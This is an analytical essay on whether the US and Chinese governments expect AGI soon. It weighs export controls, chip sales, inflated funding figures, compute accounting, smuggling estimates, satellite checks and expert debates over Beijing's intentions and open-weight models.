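The export controls are the best evidence that American officials consider computing power strategically important. The first controls came out weeks before ChatGPT, so excitement about chatbots can't have caused them. The Biden administration publicly justified the controls by citing weapons and surveillance, which are sufficient reasons without AGI. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, cite reports that the administration also wanted to secure a lead in AGI. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, said in March 2025 that he expected systems fitting the description of AGI within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's term. Someone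 who had inferred a belief in AGI from the controls would therefore have been right about at least one important official.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If all of them were as powerful as the H200, they would add about a fifth to the Institute for Progress's estimate of China's AI computing power at the end of 2026. Tencent, which the Pentagon now lists as a Chinese military company, had approval for 150,000.

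Washington had agreed to a very large sale, but none of these chips had shipped by May, and Beijing later let few of them in. An observer who looked only at deliveries would have wrongly concluded that Washington was still refusing to sell them.

Trump said the sales would support American jobs and bring in money for taxpayers, with the government taking 25 percent of the proceeds. He also said that the conditions protected national security and that Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips weren't part of the deal. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had given a more strategic reason for selling the weaker H20, saying it would get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. With the same thinking, an order Trump signed that month, reproduced in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025), aimed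 to get other countries to adopt American AI and so secure "continued technological dominance" for the United States.

These reasons fit poorly with a belief that AGI is near and decisive. An official who thought the next two years would settle the contest wouldn't give a rival more computing power now in return for market share later. Washington offered the chips and Beijing refused them for much the same reason, since both expected imports to hold back China's own chipmakers. Each government seems to have cared more about who would supply chips in the 2030s than about how many China had in 2026.

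In Washington's case, this can be checked against public statements. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser when the sales were approved, had written in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had turned out to be wrong. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also thought the Trump administration was more skeptical of AGI than its predecessor. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the sales for months and become close to Trump, so the decision might have been the same even if Sacks had believed in AGI.

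Policy tightened again in November 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to chips in overseas data centers. This needn't mean that anyone in the White House had changed their mind about AGI, because the rule came out during a scandal over Nvidia's links to China, and both parties' leaders in the House wanted chip limits in the annual defense bill. The Senate's spending bill would give the bureau that enforces export controls $414 million, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is nearly as much as the Senate draft allows for Genesis, though the bureau controls exports of much more than AI chips.

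### What an analyst in Beijing could conclude

| Evidence given most weight | Likely conclusion about Washington | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches and official terms | It expects superintelligence soon and thinks the first to build it will dominate | "Super intelligence" legally includes ordinary AI |
| Export controls | It thinks computing power could decide the contest, perhaps through AGI | Controls also serve military aims |
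| H200 licenses | It doesn't expect the next few years to be decisive | Lobbying and revenue could explain them |
| Federal budgets | It sees AI mainly as a tool for scientific research | Companies pay for the frontier |

An analyst could support each of these four conclusions about the same government with genuine documents. Someone determined to find an AGI program could also quote the Energy Department's plan to develop "self-improving AI models" without mentioning that these are for scientific research. *Asharq Al-Awsat* gave most weight to the Super Intelligence Force and Clayton's warning, and concluded that the White House now treats AI as a national security matter and a weapon in its competition with China. An editor who started with the budget might have concluded instead that the government was neglecting AI.

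Americans also disagree about what to do if superintelligence is possible. In autumn 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning it, according to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. They take the technology at least as seriously as Clayton does, but if a government shared their views, its budget would look like that of a government that doubted superintelligence was possible.

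Where advisers have testified to their beliefs, chip policy matched those beliefs better than spending did. The administration whose adviser expected AGI within a few years tightened chip controls, and the one whose adviser doubted a rapid takeoff loosened them. Energy Department spending on AI rose from $769 million in fiscal 2025 to $889 million in fiscal 2026, as the more skeptical administration took over. Two administrations are a very small sample, and lobbying explains part of the difference. Still, this is a reason to give Beijing's refusal of the H200 more weight than the size of its chip funds as evidence of its beliefs about AGI.

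It is also a reason to give less weight to the lack of any sign that Beijing is making a major investment in a Manhattan Project for AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke cite this as part of their evidence that China isn't racing to AGI. But the Biden administration didn't fund such a project either, although its AI adviser thought AGI was probably only a few years away.

Outsiders know about Huang's lobbying because American reporters investigated it, and about the licenses because a congressman published them. If ByteDance lobbied Chinese officials before those officials relaxed their limits on the H200 in July 2026, outsiders probably won't find out, and foreign analysts may keep attributing the decision to a change in Beijing's strategy.

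## Inflated announcements and hidden figures

In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and said the figure would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She didn't say that the money came from the government or paid for research, but commentators soon compared the $70 billion with the Pentagon's AI research budget. Figures like this make China look more committed to AI than it is, while secret budgets, smuggled chips and unlisted computers have the opposite effect. An analyst can't assume that these errors cancel out.

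### From targets to spending

Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, estimated for CSET that China's government spent between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research and development in 2018. They multiplied the Finance Ministry's totals for research by AI's likely share, which they estimated from grants and calls for proposals. That share depended heavily on what counted as AI. Of 594 projects in the calls, 22 mentioned AI, intelligent systems or methods such as neural networks. When they also counted robotics and anything "smart", the number rose to 85. They considered their total reliable only to within an order of magnitude, but they could still conclude that spending of tens of billions a year was very unlikely.

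Much of the confusion came from guidance funds, which are state-backed investment funds meant to attract private money. Acharya and Arnold also estimated how much these funds could have invested in AI in 2018, using deliberately generous assumptions.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fundraising targets of 48 funds with a plausible link to AI | $628 billion |
| Most they had probably raised by late 2018 | $209 billion |
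| Most they could have invested that year | About $40 billion |
| Part that could have gone to AI businesses | $2–8 billion |

The targets were therefore about 80 to 300 times a year's investment in AI. Even the last row doesn't measure research spending, because a company that sells shares to a fund can spend the money on offices or salespeople.

Guidance funds across all industries had the same problem. Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021) found in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* that by early 2020 China had 1,741 funds with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan, of which they had raised 4.76 trillion, or 43 percent. Some of that money then sat idle. State auditors checked a sample of provincial venture funds in 2018 and found that one in six had never invested. China Money Network ranked state funds by their targets, so anyone who copied its list could easily mistake the targets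 for money raised.

Adding central and local funds together also counts some money more than once, as with the Big Fund's stake in the national AI fund. If a central fund puts 10 billion yuan into a provincial fund, which puts it into a city fund, all three can report the same 10 billion. Much of the "social capital" that funds raise from outside investors comes from state companies and banks rather than private investors. In four Shandong funds, the government and provincial state firms supplied 81 percent of the capital. The "AI" label on a fund is also unreliable, because many regions set up AI funds despite having few AI companies, and some managers then invested in projects that barely qualified.

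The national venture fund announced in December 2025 has a target of nearly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years. If it raised 43 percent of that, as the older funds did, and invested it evenly, it would spend about 21.5 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) a year across all the technologies it covers. It might do better than the older funds, most of which were local, but 1 trillion yuan is still a poor measure of what Beijing is spending.

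### Stargate

American announcements can mislead a Chinese analyst in the same way. In January 2025 Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-center project by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The companies, not the government, were to pay for it. More than a year later their joint venture had hired nobody and was developing no data centers, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. OpenAI had tried to build its own data centers, but lenders refused to finance them, so it turned to separate deals with Oracle and SoftBank.

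The announcement also covered work that had already begun. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that, five months before the announcement, the developer of the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had applied for a permit to build a power plant there.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated in April that Abilene was running at 0.3 gigawatts and that six other sites were under construction. If $500 billion buys the 10 gigawatts originally planned, 0.3 gigawatts costs about $15 billion, or 3 percent of the total. Actual spending was higher because it included the unfinished sites. Yet OpenAI said the same month that it had reached 10 gigawatts years early. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* shows that this total included capacity OpenAI had only contracted for, some of it from Amazon.

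Stargate was late and its headline figure was misleading, but the companies are building on an enormous scale. The New Mexico site was still under construction in September, and Epoch AI projects that it will have the computing power of 5.1 million H100s by late 2028. That would exceed most estimates of China's total computing power today.

### One computer, three totals

Governments also announce computing totals in exaflops, but the figure depends on how precise each calculation is. Scientists who simulate weather or nuclear explosions usually need 64-bit numbers. AI models work well with 16 bits or fewer, and a chip can do more of these simpler calculations in the same time.

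China's LineShine supercomputer came first in the June 2026 edition of TOP500, a ranking based on a 64-bit test. It has a theoretical peak of 2.736 exaflops, according to TOP500 (2026). Its processors double their speed each time the number of bits halves, so the same machine has three peaks:

| Precision | Theoretical peak |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2.7 exaflops |
| 32-bit | 5.5 exaflops |
| 16-bit | 10.9 exaflops |

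On AI chips the difference is usually greater, because designers devote most of the circuitry to low-precision work.

China's official total for AI computing rose about ninefold in the first half of 2025, probably mostly because the unit changed. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) gives the industry ministry's figure for the end of 2024 as 90 exaflops. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the total for June 2025 as 788 exaflops. China can't have installed that much in six months. Tao labels the 788 exaflops as 16-bit. The 90 exaflops figure belongs to a different series, and ICDS (2025), an Estonian think tank, labels that series' 2025 target as 32-bit.

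Compute totals also depend on the counting method. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) gives a 2021 total of 140 exaflops for data centers and another of 202 exaflops based on six years of server shipments, which include servers that have never been switched on.

In April 2026 the ministry reported 1,882 exaflops of AI computing. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) contrasts this figure with China's small total on the TOP500 list, but then explains that the ministry's figure would fall to between 120 and 230 exaflops by TOP500's standard. The United States publishes no national total, so nobody can compare the two countries by this measure.

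### What China keeps out of sight

The Finance Ministry's 2018 accounts show 833 billion yuan of science and technology spending, but give no specific purpose for 309 billion of it, more than a third. Acharya and Arnold presume that some of this was military. They estimate defense research spending on AI at $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion, with "very low certainty".

Procurement notices provide some of the missing information. CSET researchers examined more than 18,300 published contracts of the Chinese military and, according to the South China Morning Post, concluded that it might be spending at least as much on AI as the American military. Published contracts leave out secret ones, so they give a minimum. Foreigners can also lose access to records, as they did in 2023 when CNKI, China's main academic database, cut many foreign universities off from dissertations and statistical yearbooks.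 When a single notice disappears, though, officials may have classified the purchase, canceled it or merely cleared out an old website.

China's retreat from the TOP500 supercomputer list is a better-documented case of concealment. Jack Dongarra, the list's co-founder, said in 2023 that Chinese institutions had stopped submitting their best machines amid geopolitical tensions and American export controls. In November 2025 the fastest Chinese computer on the list ran at less than 0.1 exaflops. Seven months later China's LineShine appeared at 2.198 exaflops, so anyone who had trusted the earlier list would have underestimated China's best computer by a factor of more than 20.

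Outsiders had known for years that China had faster computers than it listed. *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* gives one machine's sustained speed as 1.05 exaflops, though its readers argued over whether this was a 64-bit or a 32-bit figure. LineShine has no dedicated AI chips, so China's silence about such machines is weak evidence of what it believes about AGI.

Smuggling and rented computing leave bigger gaps. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (spring 2026) adds up chips from every source and gives the total in H100 equivalents.

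| Source | Central estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Computing rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figures for legal purchases are the most reliable, because the sellers are listed companies. 80,000 Hours describes one smuggling network that moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million of chips, in some cases by replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The smuggling total comes from a simulation based on such cases, and a single new case can change it considerably. News of one alleged $2.6 billion scheme raised the central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

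Figures for rented computing are the least certain. ChinaTalk has confirmed chip counts for a few foreign sites, estimates the rest and multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered deals. Cloud companies know more about what their Chinese customers rent, but according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* they don't publish it.

### Independent checks

Data centers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so their cooling equipment shows roughly how much power they can use. Epoch AI measures the chillers and cooling towers in satellite images to estimate a site's total power. According to Epoch AI, the total is typically about 1.3 times what the computers use. The power left for computers limits how many chips the site can run.

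Satellite images can also show when a building starts operating. Satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so spinning fans leave colored smears in the image. Epoch AI used these smears, along with parked cars, to date the opening of buildings at Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. It estimates that the computers there use 170 megawatts and are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. But images can't show which chips are inside. If the chips were H100s, which need about 1.4 kilowatts each including servers and networking, the same power would run about 120,000 of them.

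The method can go badly wrong even in the United States, where Epoch AI can check its results against permits and company statements. On 17 April 2026 Epoch AI put Abilene's capacity at 0.6 gigawatts, and six days later it halved the figure. Its site-by-site database also covered only an estimated 44 percent of the world's computing in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Electricity gives a broader but less specific count of computing capacity, because it also serves ordinary websites, half-empty halls and less efficient chips. By SemiAnalysis's figures, China has 24 gigawatts, nearly half the American 56, and Világgazdaság adds that Chinese companies are building or have announced another 50. At Horinger's rate, the 1.8 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk places inside China would need less than 4 gigawatts. Estimates of the American lead in AI computing are larger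 than the electricity figures imply. 80,000 Hours puts it at 16 to one, while Tao cites estimates of fivefold overall and up to tenfold for high-performance clusters.

Customs data can show changes in smuggling but not its scale. After Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. This suggests that many restricted chips had passed through those countries, but some of the lost trade may have been legal, and smugglers may have found another route.

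Production figures set a firmer limit on what China could be hiding. Huawei's chips need high-bandwidth memory, which China makes in small quantities. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

The official total also makes a huge hidden stock less likely. A thousand H100s perform about one exaflop of 16-bit calculations, so 1.8 million come to about 1,800 exaflops, close to the 1,882 the ministry reported. The ministry may have counted different machines, and the close match is partly luck. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing China's AI models need, also came to roughly 2.8 million.

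### Could China hide an AGI program?

Whether a secret national program could escape these checks depends on its size. The table assumes Chinese chips as efficient as those at Horinger.

| H100 equivalents | Share of China's computing | Power for the computers | Could it stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 21 megawatts | Easily |
| 100,000 | 4% | 210 megawatts | The purpose could, but probably not the building |
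| 1 million | 36% | 2.1 gigawatts | Very unlikely |

The smallest program would fit inside an ordinary data center, and it would use fewer chips than the margin of error in estimates of chip smuggling. It could test new ideas but couldn't train a frontier model.

A program with 100,000 chips is the largest kind that outsiders could plausibly miss. It would need a campus larger than Horinger, which took nearly three years to go from cleared land to its present size. Satellites would probably find the building, as they found Soviet missile complexes, but it would look like a cloud company's data center. Beijing could also avoid building anything by reserving an existing cluster for one laboratory.

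A million chips would be slightly fewer than the roughly 1.2 million that Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, appears to have. That estimate comes from Horinger, which has 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power. To match Colossus 2 in secret, Beijing would need more than all the Chinese-made AI chips in ChinaTalk's count, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent would notice the shortage.

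ChinaTalk's upper limit of 4.8 million is the sum of four separate upper limits, so it leaves room for two million hidden chips only if all four estimates are much too low at once. If their errors are independent, the combined upper limit is nearer 4 million. Some of the chips above the central estimate would also be in foreign data centers, where a secret program would depend on foreign operators. Inside China, the margin above the central estimate is about 900,000 H100 equivalents, nearly all smuggled. Smugglers sell to many buyers, and Nvidia doesn't service what they sell, so the state would have trouble gathering these chips into one working cluster. A secret program on this scale is possible, but it would need far more smuggling than the central estimate and almost perfect secrecy.

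A state may find it harder to hide its AI researchers than its chips. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb. If China's best AI researchers stopped publishing and left their companies within a few months of one another, that would be better evidence of a secret program than a satellite image of a data center.

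## How analysts weigh the evidence on Beijing's beliefs

Specialists on Chinese AI policy mostly use the same planning documents and chip counts, but they disagree about whether Beijing is trying to build AGI. Some think China's leaders want useful technology and give AGI little thought, while others think AGI is a state goal. A middle group thinks China's laboratories expect AGI but its leaders may not.

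### Why some analysts doubt it

The newsletter ChinaTalk staged a debate in early 2025 and sided with the skeptic. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and no central project to build it. The skeptic also argued that a government in a race wouldn't hold up its own companies. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months to release it to the public, while the internet regulator finished its rules and granted a license. The delay suggests that officials didn't think a few months mattered, though Baidu could keep training better models while it waited.

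The verdict also relied on investors' reluctance to bet on AGI. That evidence is now much weaker, because start-ups have since raised far more money and companies have built much larger clusters. The argument about the leadership has weakened less.

Chan reached a similar conclusion in February 2026 and offered three explanations. He thinks Chinese policymakers aren't sure that today's methods will lead to AGI, don't expect the first country to reach it to win everything, and see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. To support the second, he quotes Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist and says that Chinese teams can "rapidly replicate" a technical path once someone has shown that it works. Yao works for a company, so his opinion is only indirect evidence about the Politburo. But a leadership that agreed with him could be certain that AGI is coming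 and still feel no need to hurry.

Two months later, Chan (2026) went further, testifying to a House committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". That goes too far, because the Five-Year Plan had directed officials a month earlier to explore paths to AGI. His earlier claim that Beijing isn't focused on AGI fits the plan better.

Chan also doubts that Beijing is hiding an AGI program. State-run institutes in Beijing and Chongqing have the term in their names, and a government that wanted secrecy would probably stop company founders from talking about AGI. This is good evidence that Beijing isn't hiding its interest in AGI, but weaker evidence against a secret program, because the United States had famous nuclear physicists before it had a secret bomb project.

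Matt Sheehan told Thompson that for Chinese leaders AI is "far and away the technology they care the most about", whereas ChinaTalk had called it one priority among many. But Sheehan also thinks that Americans fit every new result into a story about how close AGI is, while Chinese leaders look at new evidence "without the conclusion in mind". If he is right, the Politburo may have no settled belief about AGI to infer. The spending model assigns every government a probability p, but leaders who have never seriously discussed AGI may not have one. They could also make up their minds quickly once they discuss it.

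### Why others see a state goal

In his Jamestown Foundation article, Johnson calls frontier research and the spread of AI through the economy "two inseparable pillars" of one strategy. Under what the Party calls the "new national system" (新型举国体制), the state builds computing centers, runs competitions and sets standards, and companies turn the results into products, so he doesn't expect to find a Manhattan Project. An AGI effort, as Johnson describes it, would look roughly like the scattered spending that ChinaTalk's skeptic took as evidence against one.

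Almost any ambitious policy would fit this description, as it would Johnson's reading of AI Plus. But others can check his forecast that Beijing will set more prescriptive targets for computing, model capability and the use of AI agents. Ministries called for larger clusters in November 2026, but a government that only wanted adoption might have done the same. A national target for model capability would be stronger evidence for Johnson's view, and the Five-Year Plan set no target for AGI.

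William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET have argued most persistently that China is pursuing AGI. Hannas was previously the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China. In their CSET report on Wuhan, they and a colleague describe AGI as a goal that the national government shares with companies and institutes.

In an interview with Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat*, Hannas and Chang dismiss the dispute over how to translate 通用人工智能. They say that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same idea his colleague Ben Goertzel popularized in English as AGI, and that Chinese texts often put "AGI" in parentheses after it. This history is good evidence of what scientists mean by the term, but not conclusive evidence of what a city government means by it twenty years later.

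### CSET's study of 850 papers

Hannas, Chang and two colleagues also looked for evidence in scientific journals. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023) covers papers from 2018 to 2022. The researchers listed a dozen topics they thought might help AI overcome its limits, including reasoning, memory, planning and learning from a few examples. They searched Chinese and foreign databases in both languages, then picked out the best papers and searched for more work by the same authors.

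A paper needed three points to count among the best. An expert's approval was worth two points, while publication in a high-ranking journal, support from a national funder, many citations and many downloads were worth one each. After further searches and several rounds of screening, the team had 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors. Only 61 discussed AGI in general rather than a particular ability.

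The team concluded that China was actively researching general AI, mostly around Beijing. It credited five Beijing institutions with 70 percent of the papers, but this figure is probably too high because it adds up each institution's total, and many papers have authors from more than one institution. The 370 Chinese institutions averaged 3.9 papers each, which makes over 1,400, although the collection contains only 850.

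The study is decent evidence that many capable Chinese scientists were working on problems relevant to AGI. A CSET summary goes further and says that China is moving toward broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy", which the papers can't show. The researchers excluded thousands of papers on routine subjects such as driverless cars, and they acknowledge that the rest don't represent Chinese AI research as a whole. They also didn't run the same search for the United States or Britain, where it would presumably turn up many papers too. Any country with a large AI research community would produce work on vision, planning and memory, whether or not its government had heard of AGI, so the papers' likelihood ratio as evidence of Beijing's beliefs is close to one.

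The team connects the papers to the state by citing the 2017 plan, which it says names general AI as a key to dominating the field. The plan mentions the term once, in a list of research topics. The study's better evidence is that the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence won national status as the host of a key laboratory for general AI in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. Somebody in the central government was willing to support AGI research by name before it was fashionable, though that doesn't show that anyone expected AGI soon.

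The scientists may still matter as advisers. Gao Wen, one of the most prolific authors in the collection, once briefed Xi on AI, according to ChinaTalk. In February 2025, he wrote in *People's Daily* that the world was passing from weak AI to strong AI.

CSET's list could be more useful for detecting a change than for establishing what Beijing believed in 2022. It names ten authors with seven or more papers each. If most of them suddenly stopped publishing, that would be the kind of clue Flyorov noticed in 1942. But CSET's team warns that hiding research can also lead rivals to false conclusions, and cites the missile gap as the textbook example.

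### Laboratories that expect AGI and leaders who may not

Martin Chorzempa, a fellow at the Peterson Institute, thinks Chinese companies take AGI seriously, and he told Thompson that this view makes him an outlier. He points to earnings calls in which laboratories talk about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Executives want to impress shareholders on these calls, but investors can also hold them to what they say. Chorzempa's claim is about companies, so Chan could accept it without changing his view of the leadership.

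In ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". She thinks belief in AGI is spreading upward from scientists. State-backed laboratories justify AGI research as part of AI Plus, and academics write reports on how AGI would help manufacturing or public administration. The computer scientist Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 study session on AI, thinks of AGI as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world.

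China's leaders have therefore heard from at least one scientist who takes AGI seriously. They have also heard other opinions. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, says that getting AI to everyone matters more to China than chasing AGI. Qian notes that the Five-Year Plan's list of promising fields, such as robots and swarms of AI agents, closely matches what AGI-minded scientists had recommended. This suggests that those scientists influenced the drafters, though the drafters may have liked the technologies without accepting the scientists' reasons for them.

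### The route through robots

Many of these scientists think language models alone won't lead to AGI. A model trained on text learns only from what people have written about the world, so the scientists want AI to learn by acting in it. This is the idea behind embodied AI, which puts AI into robots, vehicles and other machines.

Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, describes the process as a loop. A model learns to understand language and images and to predict what will happen around it. It then controls a body, such as a robot, which acts on the prediction. The result is then used to improve the model. On an assembly line, for example, robots could move between tasks and share what each had learned.

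*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) argues that China is using embodied AI to modernize its economy and pursue AGI at the same time. It cites an October 2024 guide from the National Library of Standards that describes AGI as the last stage of embodied AI. Premier Li Qiang included embodied AI in his annual work report for the first time in March 2025. Beijing's city government planned to deploy about 10,000 robots by 2027 and create an industry worth 100 billion yuan.

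If Beijing expects to reach AGI through robotics, an analyst who looks only at data centers will underestimate how seriously it takes the goal. But counting robots wouldn't correct the estimate, because China has strong reasons to want them anyway. *Embodied AI* (Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi, 2025) emphasizes the sluggish economy and aging population, and says that a lead in robotics could help China toward AGI "in theory". MERICS lists economic growth and military power among the benefits that officials see, and adds AGI only as a possibility. In the spending model, robots have a very high ordinary return b. It would be more informative if officials made competing companies pool their robots' data to train one general model, since a government that only wanted more factory labor could let each company train its own.

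Chinese laboratories also continue to work on software. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code, and a state-backed institute in Shanghai said its system had discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. Qian thinks American laboratories would call this work an attempt at recursive self-improvement, although neither organization used the phrase. She concludes that analysts who search for American terms will miss some of the most relevant work.

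### Where the analysts part

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Hannas and Chang define AGI loosely, as the ability to learn any intellectual task that a person can, without a date. ChinaTalk's "AGI-pilled" means expecting AGI within years and investing accordingly. If Xi funded AGI research but expected results around 2045, AGI could be his goal in Hannas and Chang's sense without his being AGI-pilled in ChinaTalk's. Johnson and Chan contradict each other more directly, since Johnson calls AGI a "top-priority project" and Chan says it isn't the goal.

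Analysts also disagree about what a state institute's work shows about the state. Johnson and CSET treat an AGI institute as an instrument of government policy. According to Qian, scientists often propose these institutes and persuade officials to fund them, so the growing number of institutes may mainly show how persuasive the scientists are.

Johnson relies mostly on official documents, while Chan thinks concrete actions matter more. Qian would rather track what Chinese systems can do, because the terms each country uses don't fit the other's research. Her approach would reduce the risk of being surprised by a Chinese breakthrough, but it would not help much in working out what the Politburo expects, since laboratories may build things that leaders never asked for.

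Finally, analysts disagree about how much scarcity explains China's choices. ChinaTalk's skeptic blamed China's small clusters on a lack of belief rather than a lack of chips. Chan testified that China's focus on efficiency and adoption comes partly from policy and partly from shortages of chips and capital. Qian adds that scarcity may have changed what people believe. A researcher who can't get 100,000 good chips has a reason to favor a theory of AGI in which chips aren't decisive. If so, better access to chips could make Chinese researchers more interested in the American approach, and analysts can't treat their present views as fixed.

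### Published signs of a change

ChinaTalk's debate ended with a sign to watch for: the government or major investors radically centralizing resources while changing their public tone. Chan's three signs were a rush to import Nvidia chips, state-centralized compute and a turn away from open models. The table's last column is a rough estimate, based mostly on how long similar steps have taken in China since 2023.

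| Sign | Status in late 2026 | Other possible causes | How early outsiders would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized compute | Companies have very large clusters, but the state isn't known to have given one to a single laboratory | Chip rationing, cheap power, demand for apps | A year or more before a new campus is finished, but perhaps not at all if the state reserves an existing one |
| Closed models | Draft export controls, while open releases continue | Fear of cyberattacks, trade leverage, company profits | About three months before formal rules |
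| Rush of foreign chips | Beijing was still holding back bulk imports in November | Replacing computing that companies can no longer rent abroad | Weeks or months before larger training runs |
| Change of official tone | A clause in the Five-Year Plan and a warning in *Qiushi* | Concern about safety, fashionable vocabulary | Weeks or months before new programs |

All four signs would probably appear after the leaders had changed their minds. They could give outsiders some warning of an AGI program, but not of the decision to start one.

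Whether China has centralized its compute depends on the definition. ChinaTalk's definition, which includes investors, has been partly met because large clusters now exist. Chan looked for state control, and in February he saw no sign that Beijing was taking data centers from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. He described the national computing network as a long-term effort to organize scattered resources. An analyst could easily mistake this network for an AGI program, particularly if a chip shortage led officials to decide who could use it.

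Analysts could make a similar mistake about China's chip industry. In his testimony, Chan describes a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make China self-sufficient in semiconductors. Huawei coordinates factories and toolmakers, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. Chan attributes the urgency to American export controls. Still, the program shows that Beijing can organize a crash effort when it thinks one is necessary, so the lack of a known equivalent for AI models is slightly more informative.

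### Open and closed models

Chan reasoned that a government racing to AGI would want companies to keep their best models closed, to protect China's advantage. But most leading Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models.

Reuters reported in early July 2026 that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). In a speech that month, Xi called for openness and open source, but also for security and control. Webster concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing hadn't yet decided how to balance these aims. Lab leaders at the conference where Xi spoke reported no pressure to close their models, according to Asia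 Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

On 16 October, a hundred days after the Reuters story, two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists thresholds of two trillion parameters, 10²⁶ calculations in training, or a place among the world's top ten models. Performing 10²⁶ calculations would take 100,000 H100s about a month at 35 percent of their theoretical speed, and is about five times the computation used to train GPT-4. The drafters were evidently interested in frontier models as well as everyday chatbots.

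However, the draft leaves China's models open. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licenses. Companies must already register such exports while the ministries consider the draft, a step that ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls unprecedented. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that Beijing is showing it can stop the flow of models but isn't doing so now.

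Beijing also has plausible motives for the controls besides AGI. The same draft covers 12 solar technologies and five biomedical ones, which suggests that Beijing wants to control whatever China does well. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson warns that criminals or hostile groups could use AI to attack critical systems. The spokesperson also wants AI to remain "under human control", but a government could worry about that without expecting AGI soon.

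Companies may also close models for their own reasons. In early 2026, Alibaba kept its best model private for the first time, and some observers wondered whether the government was behind the decision. DeepSeek and Moonshot then released theirs openly, so Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* attributes Alibaba's choice to business strategy.

Letting companies release their models openly is weak evidence that a government doubts AGI. A country that is behind in AI has less to protect and can gain users and goodwill by giving its models away. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, wants to build AGI, yet the company publishes its models' weights. Open release would be stronger evidence if Chinese models took the lead and Beijing still let anyone download them.

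Chan's three signs also assume that Beijing would pursue AGI much as American companies do, with more chips, bigger clusters and closely guarded software. He warns Washington against mirror-imaging, but his list is open to the same criticism. If Beijing expected AGI to come slowly, through robots working in thousands of factories, it could believe in AGI for years without showing any of the three signs.
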